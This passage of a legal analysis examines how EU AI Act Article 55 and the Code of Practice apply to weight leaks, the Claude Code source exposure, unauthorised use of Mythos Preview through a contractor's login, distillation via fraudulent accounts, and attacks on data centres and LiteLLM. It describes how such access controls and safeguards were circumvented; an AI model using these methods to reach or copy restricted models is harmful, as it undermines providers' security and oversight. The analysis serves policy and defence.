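Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider to ensure adequate protection for "the model", without limiting this to copies on the provider's own machines. Recital 115 extends the protection to the entire lifecycle and mentions unauthorised releases, a term that fits the Miqu leak. Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice* likewise continues until the parameters are "publicly available for download". Weights that only approved researchers can download are not publicly available, so a signatory must still protect weights that it shares with selected customers.

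A provider that shares its model's weights is responsible for its own precautions but does not guarantee the recipient's behaviour. Article 55 requires an adequate level of protection, so the weights could leak without the provider breaching that duty if it had chosen its recipients carefully, kept their number small and controlled how they held the weights.

The more recipients a model's weights go to, the more likely a leak becomes. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 87% with 200. Vetting alone can't make wide distribution safe, because it would have to be almost perfect. A provider that gave a dangerous model to hundreds of recipients would find it hard to argue that approval forms were adequate, especially when it could have let researchers use the model on its own servers.

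The Code does not clearly cover recipients of the weights. The external attackers in its glossary have no existing access to the provider, and the insiders are mostly hostile people within the organisation. A customer's over-enthusiastic employee already has a copy of the weights, but is neither clearly hostile nor inside the provider. The phrase "other expected threat actors" can cover such an employee, since a provider that gives weights to customers should expect that a customer's employee might pass them on.

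The measures in Appendix 4 are also hard to apply to a customer's computer. A provider can list the customer in its register of copies, but if it doesn't manage the customer's machines, it cannot get an alert when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. It would have to meet the same objective another way, such as by supplying the hardware itself, which the Code mentions as a way to give outside evaluators access. A watermark like Miqu's offers weaker protection because it can at most help to trace a leak afterwards.

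### Accidents, unauthorised releases and publication

Recital 115 mentions accidental leakage and unauthorised releases separately but defines neither. In ordinary usage, a leak is accidental if nobody meant the weights to get out, and a release is unauthorised if the provider did not agree to it.

| Event | What happens | Example | Main duty engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | Someone with legitimate access exposes the weights by mistake | Staff leave a storage folder open to the public | Article 55(1)(d) |
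| Unauthorised release | Someone with access makes the weights public without the provider's permission | Miqu | Article 55(1)(d) |
| Deliberate publication | The provider decides to let anyone download the weights | An open release | Article 55(1)(b) |

The wording of Commitment 6 covers unauthorised releases but not accidental leakage. However, the glossary includes "accidental model leakage" at the end of its definition of insider threats. Every Security Goal must include insider threats, so every signatory must plan for accidents. The placement is odd, because a careless engineer is not usually called a threat, but it makes some practical sense. Accidents, like thefts by employees, come from people with legitimate access, and limiting how many people can handle the weights reduces both.

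The specific measures against insiders in Appendix 4.4 are less suited to preventing accidental leaks. Background checks and training on how to recognise insider threats do little to prevent mistakes. Appendix 4 also doesn't mention the obvious precaution of checking every public release for files that should not be in it.

Whether a release is unauthorised depends on whether the company, rather than an individual manager, approved it. Under Commitment 4, signatories go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A manager who publishes weights in defiance of that process would be an insider threat, because the glossary's definition covers senior management. If the company as a whole decides to publish without carrying out the process, the release is authorised, and the failure lies in how the company assessed the risk, which falls under Commitment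 4 and Article 55(1)(b).

### Claude Code and the software around a model

On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that Anthropic had exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic had published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public software registry, with a source map, a file from which programmers can recover a program's original code. Within hours people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories, which collected tens of thousands of stars and forks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code ran to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. The leak also included system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message) and switches for unreleased features, according to Expert Insights'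 *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026).

None of these reports describes a leak of model weights. Claude Code is a program people use to access Anthropic's models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains that, under Recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes an AI system when it is combined with other components, such as a user interface. The Act treats models and systems separately, and the duty in Article 55(1)(d) covers the model and its physical infrastructure. Claude Code is neither, so the leak falls outside that duty.

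There are two arguments for including the software. The Code's glossary treats versions "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model, which might suggest that the tools are part of it. However, access to a tool is a feature of the model version, while the tool's source code is separate. The better argument is that software can contain safeguards. One of the Code's recitals asks signatories to consider the software into which a model may be integrated, because it can affect how well their mitigations work. If a program contains checks on what a model may do, publishing its code makes it easier to look for gaps in them. That is a good reason to reassess the risk under point (b), even though the program is not itself a model.

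Code that runs on the provider's servers and handles the weights is a closer case because, like stolen server plans, it could help an intruder reach the model.

Anthropic described the event as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". If the package had contained the weights of a model covered by Article 55, this distinction would not have helped Anthropic. Recital 115 expressly includes accidental leakage, so providers must also protect against human error. The more useful question would be why no person or automatic check caught the file before release.

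### Why deliberate publication is no breach

The Act assumes that some providers will publish the weights of their most capable models. Recital 104 covers models with systemic risk released under free and open-source licences, and states that the licence is not a sufficient reason to exclude compliance with the Act. If publication were a failure of cybersecurity, no provider could release such a model openly and still comply, and this part of the recital would make little sense. Recital 115 refers to "unauthorised releases", which implies that a provider can authorise a release.

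By the same logic, Commitment 6 ends once a model's parameters are public or securely deleted, because there is then no secret left to protect.

When a provider publishes a model's weights, only the security commitment (Commitment 6) stops applying. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of open-source models with systemic risk still have the additional obligations, which include evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting. In August 2025 the developers' guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* listed no example of such a model with a fully open licence. The guide counts a licence as fully open only if it allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, with narrow exceptions for safety. Many more models can be downloaded than meet that standard, and Commitment 6 depends on whether people can download the weights, whatever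 the licence.

The decision to publish weights therefore falls under Article 55(1)(b). Measure 5.1 of the Code lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example safety mitigation, and the Code also counts a provider's release strategy among the possible sources of systemic risk. The provider has to get its risk assessment right before it publishes because, according to the Act's preamble (in the Future of Life Institute's copy), measures to ensure compliance may be harder to implement after an open-source release. A provider that publishes a model capable of helping with a serious attack could be in grave breach of Article 55, but for failing to mitigate the risk rather than for inadequate cybersecurity.

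The end-point "made publicly available" does not specify by whom, so on a literal reading a leak also ends the signatory's commitment for that model. It would be perverse if failing to protect the weights excused the signatory from protecting them. The better reading is that only the signatory's own decision ends the commitment, because the commitment's purpose is to prevent unauthorised releases and the Code must be interpreted in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. On that reading, the signatory may still have to ask websites to remove copies, which Mensch did not do with Miqu. On either reading, the signatory still has to answer for its security before the leak.

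### The exemption for weaker models

Signatories also do not have to apply any part of Commitment 6, the Code's security commitment, to a model with capabilities "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download.

The Code does not specify how to measure this, and the result can depend entirely on the measure. The table gives invented scores for a downloadable model and for a closed model that its provider wants to exempt.

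| Test | Downloadable model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 52 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 50 |
| General knowledge | 58 | 42 |
| Hacking | 34 | 46 |
| Average of all four | 50 | 47 |
| Average without general knowledge | 47.3 | 48.7 |

The closed model is inferior on the average of all four tests, so it is exempt. If the organisation that runs the index drops the general knowledge test from the next version, the closed model will have the higher average and the signatory must protect it, although neither model has changed. Under both versions, the closed model is far better on the hacking test, which matters most to someone planning a cyberattack.

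According to The Decoder, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly available model, in most but not all early tests by users. If the Code had existed, Mistral could have claimed the exemption for Miqu on some tests and not on others. In some tests, Miqu also beat Mistral Medium, a model stronger than Mixtral that Mistral had not published. If a leaked model counts as publicly available, which the wording allows, then on those tests the leak of Miqu would have removed the Code's protection from Mistral Medium.

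The Code sets more conditions in Appendix 2.2, which lets a signatory do less work on a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk in question. The signatory must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher, and must allow for measurement error. The exemption in Commitment 6 has none of these conditions, but it is stricter in one small respect because it requires inferior capabilities, whereas equal capabilities satisfy Appendix 2.2.

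For comparisons under Commitment 6, the glossary defines "model" as a single version, so a small version of a leading model may be exempt while the full version is not. "Capabilities" is plural, and the Code lists 14 that may give rise to systemic risk, including offensive hacking, weapons and autonomous operation. The sensible reading is that a model is exempt only if a single downloadable model is better than it at each of its dangerous capabilities. The closed model in the table would then not be exempt, because it is better at hacking. But a signatory that used an overall index could point out that Commitment 6 does not rule this out.

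### The case for the exemption

Commitment 6 does not give a reason for the exemption, but an obvious one is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a better one. Requiring the provider to secure the weaker model would cost money without making anyone safer. The exemption also fits the drafters' view of systemic risk. The statement by the experts who chaired the drafting, at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. It also warns that the compute threshold might soon capture hundreds of models. The exemption spares weaker models that are in the class mainly because of how much computing power went into them.

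The argument is reasonable, but it only concerns what a thief can do with a copy. Commitment 6 also covers unauthorised access, and Appendix 4.4 includes measures against sabotage. An attacker who secretly alters a model that thousands of businesses use can do a lot of damage even if a better model is available for free, yet the exemption removes the sabotage measures along with the rest.

A weaker model can also be more dangerous in a particular field. The developer of a downloadable model may have removed information about dangerous subjects from its training data, which Measure 5.1 lists as a possible mitigation. A closed model that is worse overall but was trained without this filtering could then be more useful for building a weapon. A thief with the closed model's weights can also search in private for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and some of those inputs will probably work on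 the version the provider still offers to customers.

The exemption also considers only a model's present capabilities. A half-trained model may therefore be exempt because many downloadable models are better, even though a thief with enough computing power could finish training it. The exemption can also begin on the day a competitor publishes a strong model and end when the provider improves its own. If a signatory relaxed its security while exempt, it could not recover weights stolen during that time. It is safer to base security on the model's expected capabilities, as Measure 6.1 already requires for models that are not exempt.

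### Whether the Act allows the exemption

Article 55 contains no exception for weaker models. In activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, as in the official text, point (d) applies to all general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider whose model doesn't belong in this class can ask the Commission to reconsider the classification, and if the Commission agrees, all the Article 55 duties cease to apply. By contrast, signatories apply the Code's exemption themselves, and it removes only the security commitment from a model that the law still treats as presenting systemic risk.

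Reading "adequate" in light of the risks, as Recital 115 suggests, closes some of the gap. Adequate protection for a model that adds little to what anyone can already download may be quite modest, but it is hard to see how it could be nothing. A signatory that left an exempt model on an open server could satisfy the Code and still breach the Act, since the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If the signatory had made an honest comparison, the Commission would probably struggle to show the intent or negligence that a fine requires. Its case would be much stronger against a signatory that had chosen its index to get the exemption.

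The AI Office may also find it hard to see how signatories use the exemption. Signatories must justify in the Model Report any reliance on a similarly safe model or replacement of a listed security measure, but the Code does not require this for the exemption. The Office can still ask, because signatories must keep track of key decisions on systemic risk and provide them on request. According to the European Commission, providers that have not signed the Code submit their own reports on how they intend to comply. They can argue that a weaker model needs less protection, but they cannot rely on the exemption itself.

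### What remains to protect after publication

After a provider publishes one version of a model, Commitment 6 still applies to its unpublished models unless they are exempt. These may include a more capable version, a version without refusals for internal testing, or the next model in training. The training data may also remain secret. Recital 104 acknowledges that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data set, and Recital 115 mentions data sets among the things worth securing.

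A provider that publishes its weights often also runs the model on servers for paying customers, and an intruder could tamper with that copy or use the servers to reach systems that hold unpublished models. Commitment 6 no longer requires security mitigations for the published version, but Article 55(1)(d) still covers "the physical infrastructure of the model" and does not say when the obligation ends. Adequate protection would then have to keep the weights intact, though no longer secret.

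The published file also needs protection against tampering. If someone replaces the official download with an altered copy, everyone who then builds on it receives the altered model. The provider can reduce this risk by controlling who may change the download page and by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, which users can use to check that their copy is genuine. The Code does not require this, because its commitment has ended by the time the file is published. Article 55 plausibly does, for as long as the provider goes on supplying the model, because the precaution costs little and a tampered copy could reach thousands of users.

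## Unauthorised use of a hosted model and copying through its outputs

A provider that keeps its weights secret usually hosts the model, running it on servers and selling access to customers, so people can benefit from the model without holding the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on the answers of its Claude models. That spring a group of outsiders reportedly used a model that Anthropic had kept from the public. Nobody reported that weights had left the company in either case, so the question is whether a duty to protect "the model" covers its use and its answers as well as its weights.

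### How customers reach a hosted model

A customer opens an account, accepts the provider's terms and usually gives payment details. People can type requests into a website or an app. A business that wants its own software to use the model gets a key, which is a long secret string that identifies the account. The software sends the key with each request to the provider's interface, an internet address that accepts requests from programs. The provider's servers check the key, run the model and return the answer without sending the weights to the customer.

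Anyone who holds a customer's access key can use it, and the provider can't distinguish a thief from the customer unless it also checks where requests come from or whether they fit the account's usual activity. Customers can also reach some models through cloud companies, and vendors who help a provider develop its models may have logins to a separate environment.

### Who used Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model good enough at finding software weaknesses to enable dangerous cyberattacks, so it gave access only to selected companies that could use it to strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that there were about 40 of these companies.

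Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and guessed the model's online location with the help of information leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) adds that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

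Anthropic told CBS News that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments. It had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It confirmed few of the report's details. Bloomberg had an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. The members' claim that they used Mythos only for harmless tasks is weaker, because they had a motive to make it. They reportedly avoided hacking tasks to reduce the risk of detection, which suggests that they expected Anthropic to notice misuse but not access alone.

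David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His criticism of wide distribution is fair, but the leak reportedly came through Anthropic's own contractor, so having fewer partners might not have prevented it.

### Whether using a model counts as access

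Recital 115 mentions "unauthorised access" next to model theft. This could mean access to the model's files, as when an intruder opens the storage that holds the weights, or use of the model by someone the provider has not admitted. The neighbouring words favour the first meaning, since cyberattacks and theft are usually aimed at assets. But the same sentence concerns systemic risks from malicious use, and anyone who can send requests to a dangerous hosted model can misuse it, so the second meaning should count too. This conclusion does not depend on the broad reading of Article 55(1)(d), because keeping outsiders out of a computer service is cybersecurity in the ordinary sense.

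The *Code of Practice* repeats the phrase in Commitment 6, but its measures on interfaces deal with software that can access the weights. This includes the program that answers customers' requests, so a signatory has to stop intruders from using it to copy the weights. A signatory has to rely on the Code's general measures, such as multi-factor authentication and monitoring, against a person who only asks the model questions, because that person never accesses the weights.

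Commitment 5 also applies, because the Code classes staged access as a safety mitigation. Anthropic staged access to Mythos by giving it only to selected companies, which could work only if the login system kept everyone else out. A provider could meet Commitment 5 by choosing its partners well and still fail under Commitment 6 because a contractor's login gave access it should not have. Because the access limits were a safety measure, bypassing them also counts as circumvention under the recital, though the Commission would not need that argument to bring a case.

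Anthropic has not published the details needed to judge whether the protection was adequate. A hard-to-guess address gives little protection once someone has guessed it, so the servers should also have checked whether each account was entitled to use Mythos. If they did check, and the contractor was entitled, the failure was an insider's, and the adequacy of the protection depends on how closely Anthropic vetted and monitored its vendors. If they did not check, the lapse is harder to excuse because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release. In either case, outsiders used the model regularly for at least two weeks, which counts against the provider.

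The Act may not have applied to Mythos in April 2026. It would have applied if Anthropic had supplied the model to a customer in the EU in the course of business, but the reports name large American companies without saying where their staff used it. The article on fines did not yet apply. After a similar event today, a signatory would have to decide whether it was a "serious cybersecurity breach" that it must report within five days. Even if the known users are hobbyists, the provider cannot know at the outset who else has the login, so the cautious choice is to report.

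### Intruders, stolen keys and customers who break the terms

People can misuse a hosted model with very different rights of access, and the provider's responsibility differs accordingly.

| Person | Credentials | What the provider must answer for | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who exploits a flaw | None | The flaw, and how long it stayed open | Article 55(1)(d) |
| Holder of a stolen key | Genuine, but someone else's | How much one key opens, and how fast the provider cancels it | Article 55(1)(d), where the access adds to systemic risk |
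| Holder of an account under a false identity | Genuine, but obtained by deception | How it checks new customers | Disputed |
| Customer who breaks the terms of use | Genuine and their own | How it detects and responds to misuse | Contract, and Article 55(1)(b) if the use is dangerous |

A stolen key usually does more harm to its owner, who pays the bill, than to the public. If anyone can buy access to a model, a thief gains only access they could have bought, plus the ability to use it under someone else's name. A stolen key matters much more when it gives access to a restricted model, or when the provider has relaxed its safeguards for the customer, as it might for a vetted security researcher. The adequate level of protection should therefore be higher for those keys. The forum members who used the contractor's login to reach Mythos were in much the same position as people with a stolen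 key, even if the contractor lent it willingly.

A customer who breaks the provider's terms has permission to use the model but uses it in a way the terms forbid. If every such breach made access unauthorised, a provider could widen or narrow its own legal duty by editing its terms. Harmful use by these customers is better treated as a risk from the model's use.

The hardest case is an account obtained by deception. The provider agreed to open it, but thought the customer was someone else or was in a different country. Anthropic's accusations of distillation mostly involve such accounts.

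### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer chooses a skill, such as writing software, and prepares many requests that call for it. The developer sends these to the teacher, collects the answers and discards the poor ones, then trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same requests.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. For an answer of *n* tokens, training reduces the student's loss, which is

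loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ)

where qₜ is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher chose at position *t*. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.1, that word adds about 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the word adds only about 0.2. Over many thousands of answers the student learns patterns that carry over to requests it has never seen. A company that distils its own model can do this more efficiently, because it can see the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token, while a customer usually sees only the chosen one.

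Developers can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, then train the student to produce highly graded answers more often. The student learns from these grades without copying the teacher's sentences.

The student does not receive the teacher's weights, design or training data. Its developer starts from a model it already has and still needs chips and engineers. The filters on the provider's servers do not apply to the student, just as they do not apply to stolen weights. The student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the training answers include refusals, and someone collecting answers about programming has little reason to include any.

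Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Anthropic makes the same point to customers on its support pages. The argument is reasonable, but a copier can add safeguards of its own, so how safe a copy is depends on what its maker wants from it. For example, according to the same post, DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek's own models would learn to steer away from censored topics.

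The maker of the copy may also have duties under the Act, as the provider of a new model, if it places the copy on the EU market. Distillation can save computing power, so the copy might stay below the Act's compute threshold, but the Commission could still classify it as a model with systemic risk.

### The accusations and the replies

In its post of 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it alleged that the developers had reached Claude through resellers that use large networks of accounts. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The developers' requests focused on programming,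 the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

Anthropic said it had identified the developers with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger effort. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (Avcioglu, 2026) put it at 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The table compares the September figures, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), with those from February.

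| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No figure reported |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | More than 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
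| Xiaomi | Not accused | More than 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the table cannot rank the developers, and some of the growth may come from better detection.

The companies have said little in reply. CNN asked the three developers named in February for comment, but its article includes no response from any of them (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Alibaba had no comment on the June letter (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). On 8 September, three US security agencies named six companies, including Alibaba and the three from February, and alleged "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation" (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In response, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and described distillation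 as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Anthropic competes with these companies and used the February post to argue for export controls on chips, so its account is not impartial. But Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a US Senate committee in written testimony that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies extracting capabilities in this way (Toner, 2026). When US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that the evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Toner and these researchers can both be right, because a provider can tell from its logs that a company sent millions of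 requests, but not how much of a particular model's ability came from the answers.

### How much ability a copy gains

Researchers would measure the gain from distillation by training the same student model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and comparing the results on the same tests. Anthropic's February post reports the number of exchanges but contains no such comparison. EconoTimes notes that the later disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector either.

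Indirect evidence suggests that copying a model through its outputs brings a real but uneven gain. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, which they would be unlikely to do if little ability carried over, although they have better access to the original model than an outsider does. If Anthropic identified MiniMax correctly, the company's quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that it valued the answers.

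Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation vary widely by skill. A developer without a full training process for a skill can improve a lot, and quickly, by using a leading model's answers. The article describes most distillation as more mundane, with the stronger model cleaning and refining data the developer already has. This is informed opinion, not measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that each of the 151 million exchanges taught the copying model something new. It also implies that the risk depends on the skill. A developer that lacks good training data for hacking could gain a lot from a model that is good at it, and the provider should give that more weight than the total number of requests.

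### Whether distillation is theft of the model

Some witnesses before the US Congress have called distillation theft. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to a House committee, listed it with espionage among the methods used "to steal and subvert American AI". Under Article 55, the best argument for this view is that a model's abilities make it valuable and dangerous. If a competitor acquires them through distillation, the public faces much the same risk as if the competitor had stolen the weights, and in either case the provider cannot recall the copy. Recital 115 is about systemic risk, so the result should arguably matter at least as much as how the competitor obtained the abilities.

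But the method of copying matters because the wording protects "the model". Distillation, which trains a new model on the provider's outputs, leaves the provider's weights intact and secret, and the copier uses the servers only to ask questions, as they are meant to be used. The new model has its own weights and has learned only the skills its maker sampled. The assets that the recital suggests securing do not include outputs, which the provider sells. If training on outputs were theft of the model, a customer who trained a small email sorter on a few thousand purchased answers would also be committing theft, unless the provider's permission made the difference, in which case the offence would depend on the provider's terms.

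Just Security makes a more useful distinction between distillation as a technique, which is often legitimate, and campaigns that rely on fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of defences. Applied to the recital, this distinction makes the developer's means of access the problem. A developer that opens thousands of accounts under false identities, in a country where the provider has refused to sell, has gained unauthorised access in the ordinary sense, whatever it does with the answers. A developer that uses its own name but breaks a clause against training competing models has not gained unauthorised access in that sense.

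This is the better reading of Article 55(1)(d) because it relies on a phrase in the recital and does not stretch "theft" to cover the sale of answers. Its drawback is that two developers could make identical copies and only one copy would raise a cybersecurity question.

### What each answer would require

If distillation is theft, a signatory must keep the systemic risk from it acceptable under Commitment 6. That duty would then include limiting queries, checking new customers' identities and detecting accounts that act together. The Code's list of security measures contains none of these for customers' accounts, so the signatory would have to devise its own. It could not exclude large competitors by citing the Code's figure of EUR 1 million for an attacker's budget, because after a year of public accusations those competitors are plainly "other expected threat actors".

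Limits on each account would achieve little on their own. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in spring average about 26 a day for each account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit low enough to stop the campaign would also block ordinary customers. Providers can detect such a campaign from patterns across accounts, including shared payment methods, matching timing and thousands of similar requests, so adequate protection would mostly consist of looking for those patterns.

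EconoTimes reports that, in its October update, Anthropic said early results showed its new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99% and wrongly blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. These are the company's own figures, and they measure data, not the ability distillers gained from it. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, close to the total that prompted the complaint in February. But if the figures hold up, a provider that did nothing could not easily claim that effective measures would cost too much.

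If the duty is read as covering unauthorised access, it would include identity checks and the detection of coordinated false accounts, but not limits on customers who use their own names. Providers would also have a reason not to disclose fraudulent accounts, because each published count would show the AI Office how many got through their checks. The Office could weaken that incentive by treating detection and disclosure as signs of adequate protection, since a provider that finds no such accounts may not be looking for them.

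If neither phrase covers distillation, the provider must rely mainly on private law. Contract law lets it close accounts and sue for breach of its terms, but the other party to the contract may be a reseller or an invented person, and the developer behind them may be beyond the reach of the provider's courts. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers sent to any paying customer hardly qualify. The hidden reasoning a model produces before it answers is a better candidate, and Anthropic says it encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent its extraction. A developer that reconstructed such reasoning would be more exposed to a claim than one that saved the finished answers.

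The provider would still have a duty under Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a copy trained on its model's outputs could learn to do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, the provider would have to consider that risk when deciding who gets access and how much of the model's reasoning to show.

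## Attacks on servers and data centres

Thieves, intruders and copiers want a working model, but other attackers try to disable it or damage it while pursuing another goal. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a software package that thousands of companies use to connect their applications to AI models. Article 55(1)(d) explicitly protects a model's physical infrastructure, so it seems to cover the drone strikes more clearly than the LiteLLM attack, although the Code of Practice barely covers such strikes.

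### The drone strikes in the Gulf

On 2 March, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran was retaliating for a joint US-Israeli military campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out fires caused further damage. In April a second Bahrain site failed, taking AWS's whole Bahrain region offline.

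Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that at the end of April AWS's status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, and that Amazon expected repairs there to take several more months. Amazon suspended billing in the region and advised customers to move to other regions and restore what they could from remote backups. On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centres within a region). AWS spreads each region over several zones so that the others can take over when one fails, but the damage in Bahrain was too great for this design to withstand. The company said most customers had moved before the losses became permanent.

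Neither Help Net Security nor Khaleej Times names an AI model that went offline. The clearer effect is on plans for AI data centres. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in late October that work on more than $100 billion of large projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite much higher insurance costs. The UAE was considering whether to spread its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 18 possible targets, including large American technology companies and G42, the Emirati company leading the campus project.

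### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets one application send requests to models from many providers, so machines that run it often hold access keys for those models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes two malicious versions that appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. They collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the machines that installed them. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran while building LiteLLM. It says PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes, but its advice covers anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours. The company replaced its credentials, hired Google's Mandiant security team and released a clean version on 30 March.

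The exposure was short, but a security firm later linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from the company. Mercor confirmed the breach but not the gang's claim, and reports that the stolen data included its customers' data sets were unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Leaked Mercor information reportedly helped outsiders reach Anthropic's Mythos model that April,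 and it may have come from this breach.

On 21 October attackers struck LiteLLM again. LiteLLM (2026) says its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so a valid signature gave users no warning. Help Net Security reported that less than five hours after the malware first sent out stolen data, the attacker was checking whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. LiteLLM withdrew the release the same day, and in November it stopped signing releases with a stored key.

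### What "the physical infrastructure of the model" covers

The Act does not define "the physical infrastructure of the model". The phrase must at least include the servers that respond to users, the storage that holds copies of the weights, and the cluster of chips that trains the model. A training cluster is part of one model's infrastructure only until training ends, and then it becomes part of the next model's.

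Recital 115 uses the narrower word "servers", but it also recommends "cyber and physical access controls". Physical access controls include fences, guards and locked doors, which implies that protection extends to the building. In any case, the recital could not exclude storage or buildings.

Whether "physical infrastructure" includes power and cooling depends on what the protection is for. If the duty only aims to keep intruders away from the model, a substation outside the fence hardly matters, because nobody can steal weights through it. The substation does matter if the duty also aims to keep the model running, since cutting the power would stop the model as effectively as bombing the servers.

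Ownership and location of the servers matter less. Article 55 refers to the infrastructure "of the model", which may belong to a cloud company. A provider that rents its servers cannot guard them itself, so it has to choose a cloud company with adequate security and require that security in the contract. The same applies to servers in Bahrain or the UAE, because someone who steals weights there can use them anywhere.

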